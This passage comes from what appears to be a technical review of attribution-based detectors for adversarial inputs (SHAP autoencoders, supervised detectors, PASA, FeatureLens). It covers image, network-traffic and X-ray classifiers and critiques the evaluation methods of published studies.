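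3. Train detectors on the penultimate SHAP values, using the predicted class, the margin over the runner-up and, if the number of classes allows, all classes.
4. Add SHAP values from one early, one middle and one late block, summed by channel, then from all the blocks together. Train an activation control for each.
5. For every candidate, omit one attack family at a time from training. Set the threshold on clean validation inputs, and record the true positive rate for the omitted family at the required false positive rate.
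6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and rank the candidates by their worst result over the omitted families.
7. Choose the cheapest candidate whose result is indistinguishable from the best, and run it once on the test inputs.

Step 7 requires an estimate of the noise. With 1,000 adversarial validation inputs, a true positive rate of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing two detectors on the same inputs and counting only those on which they disagree is more precise. If the first detector catches 30 attacks that the second misses, and the second catches 15 that the first misses, the first catches 15 more, with a standard error of about √45 = 6.7. This is modest evidence that the first detector is better, and may not justify computing SHAP values for 27 blocks.

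Trying many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. If 20 equally good detectors each have a true rate of 0.90 and independent errors of this size, the best validation result will average about 0.918. Testing the winner on the untouched test inputs corrects for this, provided the builder doesn't return to step 3 after seeing the result.

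## Training a detector on clean inputs only

A detector trained on labelled attacks depends on which attacks its builder chose. The builder can avoid that choice by training only on attribution vectors from clean inputs and flagging any input whose vector differs too much from them. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a vector into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it from them. Sharma and colleagues report very few errors with such a detector on network traffic, but gaps in their test could explain much of that result.

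### How an autoencoder flags an input

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder E turns an attribution vector z into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder D turns the code back into a vector of the original length. Training adjusts the weights of both to minimise the mean squared error over K clean vectors:

L = (1/K) · Σ ‖zᵢ − D(E(zᵢ))‖²

Because the code is too short to hold every detail, the autoencoder has to learn regularities in the clean vectors, such as which SHAP values rise together. Its reconstruction error should then be low for new clean vectors and high for vectors that break those regularities. The detector uses this error as its score.

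Suppose each vector has two SHAP values, z₁ and z₂, and z₁ is about twice z₂ for clean inputs. An autoencoder that compresses each vector to one number could compute c = 0.4z₁ + 0.2z₂ and reconstruct the vector as (2c, c).

| Input | Vector | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean | (4.2, 1.9) | 2.06 | (4.12, 2.06) | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | (1.5, −1) | 0.4 | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.45 |
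| Adversarial, usual ratio | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Unusual clean | (3, 3) | 1.8 | (3.6, 1.8) | 1.80 |

The builder sets the threshold from held-out clean inputs, as for a supervised detector. If ten of 1,000 errors on clean inputs exceed 0.15, a threshold of 0.15 should give a false positive rate of about 1%. With this threshold, the detector catches the adversarial input in the second row but misses the one in the third, whose SHAP values keep the usual ratio. It also wrongly flags the unusual clean input.

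In the earlier example, principal component analysis discarded the one direction that revealed the attack. An autoencoder also loses information when it compresses a vector, but this loss is useful for detection because the reconstruction error measures the part of the vector that the code leaves out.

If the autoencoder's code is too long, the autoencoder can copy any SHAP vector, including an adversarial one. For a CIFAR-10 network with 64 penultimate neurons, the 640 logit-based SHAP values have only 64 degrees of freedom. A linear autoencoder with a 64-number code could therefore reconstruct every vector perfectly, and every input would score zero. The code has to be much shorter than 64 numbers for the detector to work.

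The scale of each SHAP value also affects its contribution to the squared error. If the typical error is 1 for one value and 0.1 for another, the first contributes 100 times as much. Standardising each value beforehand removes this imbalance, but it also magnifies noise in values that hardly vary.

### An autoencoder for network traffic

Sharma and colleagues tested their detector on CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices on a testbed where researchers carried out 33 kinds of network attack. The protected classifier is a feedforward network that labels each traffic record benign or malicious from 39 features. An adversarial input here is a record perturbed to change this label. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the 39 SHAP values of unperturbed records. The threshold of 0.02 comes from the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean validation records.

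They compared it with an "adversarially trained" model, using 10,000 clean records and 10,000 adversarial records for each attack.

| Errors per 10,000 records | SHAP autoencoder | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM records missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD records missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool records missed | 96 | 3,351 |

A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 100 of 10,000 clean records, not 45. The difference isn't alarming, since rounding the threshold or using a small validation set could cause it.

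A more serious problem is that, according to the paper's equations, the detector's vectors come only from records whose true label is malicious. An attacker hides malicious traffic by making the classifier label it benign, so the detector has to check records that the classifier labels benign. Most of those would normally be genuine benign traffic, which the autoencoder was not trained on. The 45 false alarms therefore can't be used to estimate how often the detector would flag ordinary benign traffic.

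This choice could also make the task much too easy. If the explained output is the score for "malicious", the SHAP values have a high total for correctly classified malicious records and a low total for those that an attack has disguised as benign. An autoencoder trained only on vectors with high totals might do little more than flag low totals, and it would then also flag most benign traffic. Running the detector on clean benign records and comparing it with a rule that uses only the classifier's output would show whether this is happening.

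As mentioned earlier, the FGSM and DeepFool columns in the paper's table of SHAP values match. But the detector missed 52 FGSM records and 96 DeepFool records, so the two test sets can't have been the same. Most likely, somebody copied one column over the other by mistake. The detection counts may still be correct, but the table can't support the paper's claim that each attack leaves its own pattern.

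The PGD column has different values and suggests another reason detection was easy. A feature that marks Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rises from 37th place on clean traffic to 10th under PGD, and the time between packets rises from 33rd to 4th. Sharma and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation but don't require the result to describe traffic that a device could send. If PGD produces combinations of features that never occur in practice, an autoencoder trained on the 39 raw features might catch them without any SHAP values, but the paper doesn't include this control.

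It is also unclear what the adversarially trained model is. The paper describes it in one place as trained on FGSM inputs, and in another describes both models as autoencoders trained only on clean data. If it is an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct FGSM inputs, it learned to give low errors to the inputs it should flag, so outperforming it would mean little. The paper also omits the perturbation limit for FGSM and PGD, so nobody can reproduce the test or tell how strong the attacks were. The attacker knows the classifier's weights but does not try to evade the detector. The "attack success rate" of at most 0.96% is just the number of missed records divided by 10,000.

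### One autoencoder for each class

A single autoencoder trained on all classes learns to reconstruct the explanation patterns of both cars and cats, so it may accept a car's pattern even when the classifier has labelled the image "cat". Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, avoid this by training a separate autoencoder for each class. They run the classifier on a new image, pass the explanation to the autoencoder for the predicted class, and compare the reconstruction error with that class's threshold.

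Their explanations are input gradients, not SHAP values. The gradient is the rate at which the predicted class's score changes with each pixel. In a purely linear model, it is the same for every input with the same predicted class, so it couldn't reveal an attack, whereas SHAP values would still vary with the pixels. The method therefore relies on the network being nonlinear.

They tested it on MNIST, with autoencoders that compress the 784 gradient values of each digit into 64 numbers. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and MIM, an iterative attack that accumulates gradients from earlier steps. The table shows the AUC averaged over the ten classes.

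| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| PGD | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| MIM | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The same ten autoencoders detected all three attacks, which is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one of them. But the attacks are similar, since each moves pixels by the sign of a gradient. Detection was weakest for small FGSM perturbations, though few of these succeeded. At ε = 0.05, only 5,797 of 70,000 digits fooled the classifier. The average AUC for these is given as over 95% in the main text but 0.930 in the detailed results.

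The AUC figures are more useful than the paper's accuracies. For FGSM at ε = 0.3, the test set has 60,287 adversarial digits and 10,000 clean ones, so a detector that flags everything is 86% accurate. Ko and Lim's detector reached 97%, but they don't explain how they chose the ten thresholds used to get this figure. If they used adversarial digits to choose them, 97% is an overestimate.

Ko and Lim also argue that the supervised detector of Fidel and colleagues performs worse on unknown attacks. The concern is reasonable, but Fidel and colleagues' reported AUC hardly changed when they left one attack at a time out of training.

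Training a separate autoencoder for each class requires more clean data than training a single shared one. If 1,000 validation inputs are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has 100, and a threshold at the 99th percentile depends on the one or two largest reconstruction errors in that class. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 autoencoders, or one autoencoder that also takes the predicted class as input.

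### Does the explanation fit the predicted class?

*Using Explainability To Detect Adversarial Examples* (Amosy, 2019) presents EXAID, a detector trained without adversarial examples. EXAID trains one binary classifier for each class to decide whether a set of pixel-level SHAP values is a typical explanation for that class. A clean, correctly classified CIFAR-10 picture of a car provides one good example, its SHAP values for "car", and nine bad examples, its SHAP values for the other nine classes. Clean images that the network misclassifies provide a few more bad examples.

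These substitutes for attacks differ from real ones in the total of their SHAP values. A clean car has a low "cat" score, so its SHAP values for "cat" have a low total, but an adversarial car labelled "cat" has a high one. In the earlier example with two neurons and classes A and B, a clean input from A, used as a bad example for B, has the SHAP values (−2, −1) for B. A clean input from B might have (1, 2), and the adversarial input has (−0.5, 1). A detector could separate the two clean inputs by accepting any vector with a positive total, which would miss the attack, or by requiring a positive value for neuron 1, which would catch it. The training data doesn't determine which rule the detector learns.

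In practice EXAID seems to learn more than the total. Amosy tested it with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and varied the perturbation size over three orders of magnitude. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, none of which was designed to evade the detector. For small perturbations, EXAID typically raised the AUC from about 70% for earlier detectors to over 90%. For large perturbations on SVHN, two detectors that use hidden-layer activations were slightly better. Amosy also trained a version of EXAID with FGSM inputs at ε = 0.1 as extra bad examples.

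Amosy left out MNIST because earlier work had found that a defence's success on MNIST is a poor guide to how well it works on other data. Ko and Lim's results come only from MNIST, so they need repeating on harder images.

EXAID also reacts to clean images that are unlike its training data. When Amosy gave images of house numbers to the CIFAR-10 network, the detector separated them from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 0.86. When CIFAR-10 images were given to the house-number network, the AUC was 0.81. This is useful if the operator wants to reject such images, but flagging them counts as a false alarm when the goal is to detect attacks.

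### Supervised detectors against autoencoders on chest X-rays

The most direct comparison of the two approaches is in Watson and Al Moubayed's *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). They protected a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses an enlarged heart from chest X-rays with 82% accuracy. They computed SHAP values for the pixels with a gradient-based explainer, and attacked the network with PGD under the L∞ distance and Carlini-Wagner under the L2 distance.

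The researchers trained two supervised detectors, one fully connected and one convolutional, on SHAP vectors labelled clean or adversarial. They also trained two autoencoders, one standard and one variational, on clean vectors only. The variational autoencoder's encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, then draws the number at random from that distribution. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual vectors.

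The table shows each detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing gives 50%. "CW" is Carlini-Wagner. The last two rows show two earlier detectors, ML-LOO and kernel density. Kernel density measures how close an input's final hidden-layer activations are to those of known inputs.

| Detector | Train PGD, test PGD | Train CW, test CW | Train PGD, test CW | Train CW, test PGD |
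|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fully connected | 99% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Supervised, convolutional | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| Variational autoencoder | 88% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 83% | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | 78% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Both supervised detectors were almost perfect on the attack they had trained on and close to chance on the other. The variational autoencoder was less accurate than they were on familiar attacks, but its accuracy did not drop on unfamiliar ones. It scored 88% on PGD and 85% or 86% on Carlini-Wagner, regardless of which attack supplied the training examples.

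The autoencoder method wasn't trained entirely without attacks. Watson and Al Moubayed passed the reconstruction errors to a support vector machine, which learned a decision boundary from both clean and adversarial errors. That boundary transfers between PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but the results don't show how a threshold set at a percentile of clean errors would perform.

The supervised detectors probably failed to transfer partly because their SHAP vectors were so long. The convolutional detector's layer sizes imply images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 150,528 SHAP values per image, and its first fully connected layer alone has 23 million weights. Each detector was also trained on only one attack. However, labelled training on one attack can produce a detector that recognises others. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based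 Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), simple detectors that use a network's internal features reached an AUC of over 98% on every attack tested across three medical image datasets, and those trained on one attack transferred well to others.

An accuracy of 88% is also too low for many uses. If the detector is wrong equally often on clean and attacked images, it flags 1,200 of every 10,000 clean X-rays. The autoencoders' error rate was about 1.6 times as high on images showing an enlarged heart as on other images. These images made up 29% of the dataset but 40% of the errors. The paper describes these errors as missed attacks in one sentence and as false alarms in another, so it isn't clear which of the two would affect these patients more often.

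Adversarial patient records were harder to detect. Watson and Al Moubayed used LAVA, which changes a few entries that are important to the classifier's prediction, to attack classifiers on two sets of records. On intensive-care records, the supervised SHAP detector was 77% accurate and the variational autoencoder 66%. On the second set, which has 62 features per patient, the figures were 81% and 53%, so the autoencoder was barely better than guessing. The classifiers still labelled 43% and 44% of the perturbed records correctly. If the detection tests included these failed attacks, that may have lowered all the scores.

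### Checks that need no trained detector

A builder can also detect adversarial inputs without training a detector. In *Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, Su, Yang and colleagues compute an explanation map for an image, remove noise from the image and compute the map again. They compare the Shannon entropy of the two maps, H = −Σ p log p, which is higher when importance is spread over more pixels. With logarithms to base 2, a map divided equally between two pixels has an entropy of 1, and one divided equally among eight has an entropy of 3. Their method accepts the image if the entropy falls after noise removal and flags it otherwise.

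The method detected between 98.8% and 99.9% of adversarial digits on MNIST for five attacks. The paper describes the false positive rate as low but gives no figure, so the detection rates mean little. The rule also has no adjustable threshold, so it flags a clean image whose entropy rises even slightly, although the paper's reasoning is only that the maps of clean images should hardly change. An operator could instead measure the change in entropy on clean images and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. The method takes about a second per image on MNIST and 50 seconds on ImageNet.

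This kind of check may not need attributions. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiology images that perturbs the input and measures how much the prediction changes. The detector uses no training or attributions, and its reported detection rates are high. A similar check would take little compute to run as a control for a SHAP detector.

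### Choosing between labelled attacks and clean inputs

A supervised detector can concentrate on the changes that known attacks make, while an autoencoder has to watch for every kind of departure at once. Suppose the autoencoder's code leaves out 64 directions, in each of which clean vectors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A known attack shifts the vector by 2 along one of them. The supervised detector has learned to look only at that direction, while the autoencoder adds up the squared errors in all 64. With both thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%, they catch the following shares of attacks:

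| Attack | Supervised detector | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 2, known direction | 64% | 10% |
| Shift of 2, new direction | 5% | 10% |
| Shift of 10, new direction | 5% | over 99.9% |

The supervised detector is far better than the autoencoder at finding a small change of a kind it was trained on. It is no better than guessing on an attack in a new direction, however large the change, while the autoencoder catches large changes in any direction. The autoencoder would catch 52% of the known attacks instead of 10% if its code left out only the direction those attacks affect. Shorter attribution vectors should therefore help an autoencoder, provided they keep the directions that attacks affect.

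A builder who expects both familiar and new attacks can run both detectors and flag an input if either one flags it. Setting each threshold for a false positive rate of 0.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 1%. Both detectors can use the same SHAP values, so the second adds little computation.

A detector trained only on clean inputs still needs attacks during development, because the builder has to choose the explainer, the layer and the length of the code. If the builder chooses whatever works best against PGD, the detector depends partly on PGD. The final test needs attacks that influenced none of these choices.

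The clean data must also cover the inputs the detector will receive. A new model of X-ray scanner or a software update on a network device can change clean attribution vectors without any attack. If reconstruction errors on clean inputs follow an exponential distribution and the threshold is set at the 99th percentile, a 50% rise in the average error increases the false positive rate from 1% to 4.6%. Such changes affect supervised detectors too, but an autoencoder detector treats any departure from the old clean data as evidence of an attack.

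The operator can watch for drift by tracking the share of inputs flagged, and can refit the autoencoder and its threshold on recent inputs. The operator must also refit them after retraining the protected classifier, because SHAP values depend on the classifier's weights. But recent inputs may include adversarial ones. If 2% of the validation inputs are adversarial and have the highest errors, a threshold at the 99th percentile falls in the middle of them, and the detector will miss about half of such attacks. Someone therefore has to check that the inputs are clean before refitting, especially those the old detector flagged.

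## Measuring detection of gradient-sign attacks

Published detection results for FGSM, BIM and PGD range from worse than guessing to nearly perfect. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, such as perturbation size and which inputs count as clean, so a detection rate means little without those details.

### BIM attacks on ImageNet

Saito and Wang report some of the highest detection figures. They took 10,000 ImageNet images, made an adversarial copy of each with BIM, and used integrated gradients on Inception-V3 to compute SHAP values for the pixels of all 20,000 images. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest as detectors, holding out 20% of the data for testing. They did this for three versions of BIM, all with ε = 0.1.

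| BIM version | Attack success | Logistic regression accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 99.13% | 99.16% | 99.81% |
| Targeted, random class | 98.41% | 98.96% | 99.83% |
| Targeted, second most confident class | 99.87% | 99.17% | 99.87% |

The held-out data contains 4,000 images, so the random forest made about five to eight errors per attack and the logistic regression made about 33 to 42.

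Saito and Wang's explanation is that the network can't provide enough "evidence" for its wrong answers. Across 1,000 test images, the absolute SHAP values of clean and adversarial images had clearly different distributions. In their example pair, the clean image had the larger values. Yang and colleagues found the opposite with leave-one-out attributions, which were more widely spread for adversarial images. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the attribution method, the network or the attack.

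Smaller absolute values alone can't explain the logistic regression result. Suppose clean images have the SHAP values (2, −2) or (−2, 2) and adversarial ones have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each value averages zero in both groups, so no weighted sum of the two values can separate them. Either the attack also shifted the average of some SHAP values or the detector received absolute values, but the paper doesn't specify which.

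The paper also doesn't give the scale of the input, so the size of the perturbation is unknown. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is 25.5 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. If they run from −1 to 1, it is 12.75 steps, and if they run from 0 to 255, it is a tenth of one step. In the paper's formula, ε is also the size of each BIM step, with no limit on the total, so ten steps could move a pixel by 1.0, the whole range on a scale from 0 to 1. Saito and Wang describe the attacked images as perceptually identical to the originals, so the real perturbation must have been much smaller, but readers can't tell by how much. They tested no other value of ε, so the results don't show whether the detector works on weaker perturbations.

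The paper also does not report whether an image and its adversarial copy were always kept together in the training or test set, or how failed attacks were handled. If failed attacks stayed in the test set, the detector would be recognising BIM's perturbation whether or not the attack succeeded. With a random target class, 1.59% of attacks failed, or about 32 of 2,000 test images. The random forest made only about seven errors in total, so it would have flagged at least 25 of those 32 images.

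### Explanation drift in network traffic

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*. They protected two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, that assign network traffic to ten classes. Each input is a window of five consecutive traffic records from the TON_IoT dataset. Both networks were about 96% accurate on clean windows. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changed the LSTM's prediction for 37% of windows and the GRU's for 47%.

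The detector uses explanation drift, which is the average change in the SHAP values between a clean input x and its perturbed copy x′:

D(x) = (1/F) · Σ |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|

F is the number of features. The researchers also measured the overlap, which is how many of the k most important features stayed the same. One detector flags an input if the drift is above one threshold or the overlap is below another. The other detector is a logistic regression on six summaries of the change, including the average drift, the largest change to any SHAP value and the overlap.

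| Test | Detector | AUC, LSTM | AUC, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs, KernelSHAP | Thresholds | 0.815 | 0.752 |
| 100 pairs, KernelSHAP | Logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| 2,000 inputs, GradientExplainer | Thresholds | 0.705 | 0.732 |

Maseno and colleagues conclude that drift is a useful signal but doesn't separate the two groups perfectly. The larger test supports this, although it differs from the smaller one in explainer as well as size. The larger test has no logistic regression result, so the fair comparison is between the two threshold rows, where the AUC fell by 0.11 for the LSTM and only 0.02 for the GRU. The KernelSHAP values were probably noisy too, because they came from 100 sampled feature groups per explanation, whereas TrustyAI's default is over 2,000.

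Drift is also impractical for detection because computing it requires the original clean input, which an operator who receives a suspicious record doesn't have.

In the 100-pair test, an input counted as adversarial if the attack changed its prediction and as normal if it didn't, so the "normal" inputs were failed attacks. The larger test apparently used the same rule. Its figures for the LSTM, a precision of 0.732, a true positive rate of 0.721 and a false positive rate of 0.155, are consistent only if about 37% of the inputs counted as adversarial. The GRU's figures imply 47%. Both shares match the rates at which FGSM changed the predictions. The false positive rates of 14–15% therefore describe failed attacks and don't measure how often the detector would flag ordinary traffic.

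A single threshold also works poorly for this signal because successful attacks mostly had moderate drift, while failed ones were spread over both lower and higher values. A rule that flags everything above a threshold therefore flags failed attacks with high drift along with the successful ones. A logistic regression that combines several measures has a better chance of separating the two groups, which may be why it did better on the 100 pairs.

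The study tested PGD only against the two classifiers, so it does not show whether drift detects PGD as well as it detects FGSM. At ε = 0.1, PGD changed 66% of the LSTM's predictions, compared with 38% for FGSM on the same subset.

### How detection varies with perturbation size

In the linear case, the change in every SHAP value is proportional to ε, so larger perturbations should be easier to detect. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both clean and adversarial inputs, and that an attack with ε = 8/255 raises the average score by 1. If the increase is proportional to ε, the detector performs as follows:

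| ε | Increase in average score | AUC | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 32/255 | 4 | 0.998 | 99% |

A detector tested only at 32/255 would look almost perfect but miss three in four attacks at 8/255. Yang and colleagues' multi-layer detector showed a similar drop, catching 98% of PGD attacks at ε = 0.03 and 23% at ε = 0.005.

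Real networks complicate this picture in two ways. A small ε changes the classifier's prediction only on inputs that were close to a decision boundary. If the test leaves out failed attacks, the adversarial inputs at small and large ε therefore come from different sets of clean inputs, which accounts for part of any change in the detection rate. Large perturbations can also push an input far into the wrong class, where the classifier is as confident and stable as it is on a typical clean input. A detector that relies on uncertainty may then get worse as ε grows.

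The number of attack steps also affects detection. With a fixed ε, more steps usually raise the loss further, so the classifier becomes more confident in its wrong answer, but the perturbation doesn't get larger overall. Unless clipping reduces the change, FGSM moves every value by the full ε, which gives the greatest L2 distance that the L∞ limit allows, whereas BIM and PGD can move some values by less. FGSM should therefore be at least as easy to detect from the image itself as the iterative attacks, though the iterative attacks may be easier to detect from the network's response.

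Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, provide the most detailed measurements. Their detector adds random noise to the input and measures how much the logits and the integrated-gradients attributions change:

δ₁ = ‖Z(x + η) − Z(x)‖₁ and δ₂ = ‖IG(x + η) − IG(x)‖₁

Z is the list of logits, IG is the list of attributions and η is the noise. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers set the thresholds for both measures using clean inputs. For each attack, they tested 1,000 correctly classified clean images and 1,000 adversarial ones, and repeated this ten times. They ran BIM for 10 steps and PGD for 40 steps of ε/10 from a random starting point.

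The table gives the AUC for PASA and two detectors that use no attributions. MagNet measures how well a network trained on clean images can reconstruct the input. Feature squeezing filters the image and measures how much the prediction changes.

| Detector | Data and network | Attack | ε = 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | CIFAR-10, ResNet | FGSM | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
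| PASA | CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, ResNet | BIM | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, VGG | FGSM | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, VGG | PGD | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, VGG | BIM | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| PASA | MNIST | PGD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PASA | MNIST | BIM | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
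| MagNet | CIFAR-10, VGG | FGSM | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10, VGG | PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10, VGG | BIM | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On CIFAR-10, PASA's AUC rises with ε for all three attacks, as the simple model predicts. The size of the perturbation matters as much as the choice of attack. On the VGG network, FGSM is hard to detect at ε = 8/255 but fairly easy at 64/255. MagNet, which examines only the image, detects FGSM best and BIM worst at the three smallest values of ε. PASA detects PGD better than FGSM on VGG but not on ResNet.

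On MNIST, PASA's AUC for BIM falls as ε grows and is close to chance throughout, although the same detector is nearly perfect on PGD. BIM and PGD are almost the same procedure, so the large gap is surprising. The attacks differed in step count and starting point, and the results don't show which one caused the gap. Anyone building a detector for both attacks should test it on both, with several step counts.

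Feature squeezing can fail on strong attacks because it assumes that filtering changes the prediction more for adversarial images than for clean ones. Its AUC of 0.13 on PGD means that a PGD image scored higher than a clean one only 13% of the time, so filtering usually changed the prediction less for the PGD image. Reversing the score would raise this AUC to 0.87 but lower the AUC on FGSM at the same ε from 0.76 to 0.24.

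PASA avoids this problem partly because Bhusal and colleagues chose its noise level using adversarial inputs. On MNIST, noise changes the logits more for adversarial images than for clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 it changes them less. Someone building a detector with only clean inputs wouldn't know whether to expect a larger or smaller change for adversarial images.

Their comparison also includes a detector that uses only the interquartile range of the integrated-gradients attributions, similar to Yang and colleagues' simplest detector. On the VGG network, its AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 for every FGSM, PGD and BIM setting, so it performed about as well as guessing at every perturbation size.

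### A detector that uses no attributions

If a detector can find gradient-sign attacks from the image alone, a builder has less reason to compute SHAP values. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe 51 numbers that require no access to the protected classifier:

- Nine describe the image's frequencies, such as the share of its energy at high frequencies.
- 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, including a 36-bin histogram of the directions of change.
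- Two measure the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- One measures how far the image is from a reference set of clean images.

A small classifier then labels the image clean or adversarial. The XGBoost version, which combines many decision trees, was 99.75% accurate on FGSM and 99.85% on PGD when trained and tested on the same attack. These results are about the same as Saito and Wang's random forest results on BIM, but the classifier used 51 numbers instead of 268,203.

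This is plausible because a gradient-sign attack leaves a trace in smooth areas. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky differ by 2/255. FGSM with ε = 8/255 raises or lowers each by 8/255. If the two signs are independent, the pixels move in opposite directions half the time, which changes their difference by 16/255, eight times the original difference. A person may not notice this, but it happens all over the image.

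Pixel-level SHAP values can contain the same trace. Integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so the perturbation also enters the attribution directly. A detector that receives these values could be recognising the added noise rather than a change in how the network reaches its answer. A builder can check this by training a FeatureLens-style detector on the same images and comparing the two detectors.

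FeatureLens is less accurate on attacks it was not trained on. After training on FGSM, the XGBoost version averaged 92.4% accuracy on other test sets, with an average AUC of 0.994. A version that uses a small neural network, trained on Carlini-Wagner inputs, reached an AUC of 0.992 but only 86% accuracy on DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet images. Both versions still ranked adversarial inputs above clean ones almost all the time, but the threshold from training no longer separated them as well. An operator could probably recover much of the lost accuracy by setting a new threshold on clean images.

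FeatureLens's accuracy also depends on perturbation size. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested it on images perturbed to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. Its accuracy was 86.8% at a limit of 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. They did not test 8/255, the limit at which PASA and MagNet did worst on CIFAR-10.

The FeatureLens paper also includes a proof that a linear classifier can separate clean and adversarial images, but the proof uses a different classifier for each clean image and its adversarial version. It sets the weights to the difference between the two images' features, which separates any two distinct points. This doesn't show that one set of weights works for all images, so the only evidence for FeatureLens is experimental.

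Simpler detectors have also outperformed attribution detectors on the same data. Ko and Lim compared the accuracy of their gradient-based autoencoders with published results for four earlier detectors on MNIST. A detector based on noise reduction was more accurate on FGSM at every ε they tested, with 95.1% against 92.3% at ε = 0.1. Their own method was more accurate on PGD, with 98.4% against 97.2% at the same ε. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, MagNet's average AUC over all attacks was 0.94 on MNIST, compared with 0.83 for PASA. On CIFAR-10, the two were about equal with VGG, and PASA was clearly better with ResNet.

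### Comparing results across studies

The next table lists the main results for gradient-sign attacks. For detectors that use attributions, the second column gives the layer whose units receive the attributions.

| Study | Attributions and layer | Data | Attack and ε | Result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | SHAP, penultimate | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, BIM, PGD and others, varied | AUC 0.966 | Not fixed |
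| Saito and Wang | SHAP, input | ImageNet | BIM, 0.1 on an unknown scale | Accuracy 98.96–99.87% | Not reported |
| Sharma and colleagues | SHAP, input | CIC-IoT2023 | FGSM, not reported | 99.48% caught | 0.45% |
| Sharma and colleagues | SHAP, input | CIC-IoT2023 | PGD, not reported | 100% caught | 0.45% |
| Maseno and colleagues | Change in SHAP, input | TON_IoT | FGSM, 0.1 | 71–72% caught | 14–15% of failed attacks |
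| Ko and Lim | Gradients, input | MNIST | FGSM, 0.1 | AUC 0.958 | Not fixed |
| Ko and Lim | Gradients, input | MNIST | PGD, 0.1 | AUC 0.994 | Not fixed |
| Yang and colleagues | Leave-one-out, input, for outputs at several layers | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.03 | 98% caught | 5% |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Integrated gradients, input, plus logits | CIFAR-10, ResNet | FGSM / PGD / BIM, 8/255 | AUC 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.75 | Not fixed |
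| Yang, Liu and colleagues | None | Photographs | FGSM / PGD | Accuracy 99.75% / 99.85% | Not reported |

These detectors can't be ranked fairly by their results, because the studies measure ε in different units. An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range for Ko and Lim, but a tenth of a standard deviation for most of the traffic features that Maseno and colleagues perturbed. Even with the same ε, MNIST digits on a plain black background are a much easier test than photographs.

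Accuracy, AUC and the share of attacks caught also measure different things. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, an accuracy of A only shows that the false positive rate is between 0 and 2(1 − A), because the errors could all be missed attacks or all be false alarms. For Saito and Wang's random forest on untargeted BIM, the range is 0 to 0.38%. An AUC gives even less information about performance at a particular threshold.

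The clean inputs also differ. Bhusal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used only images that the classifier labelled correctly, while Ko and Lim used the whole MNIST test set. The drift study isn't comparable with any of the others, because it counts failed attacks as normal and compares each input with its own original. The safest comparisons are between detectors that the same researchers tested on the same images.

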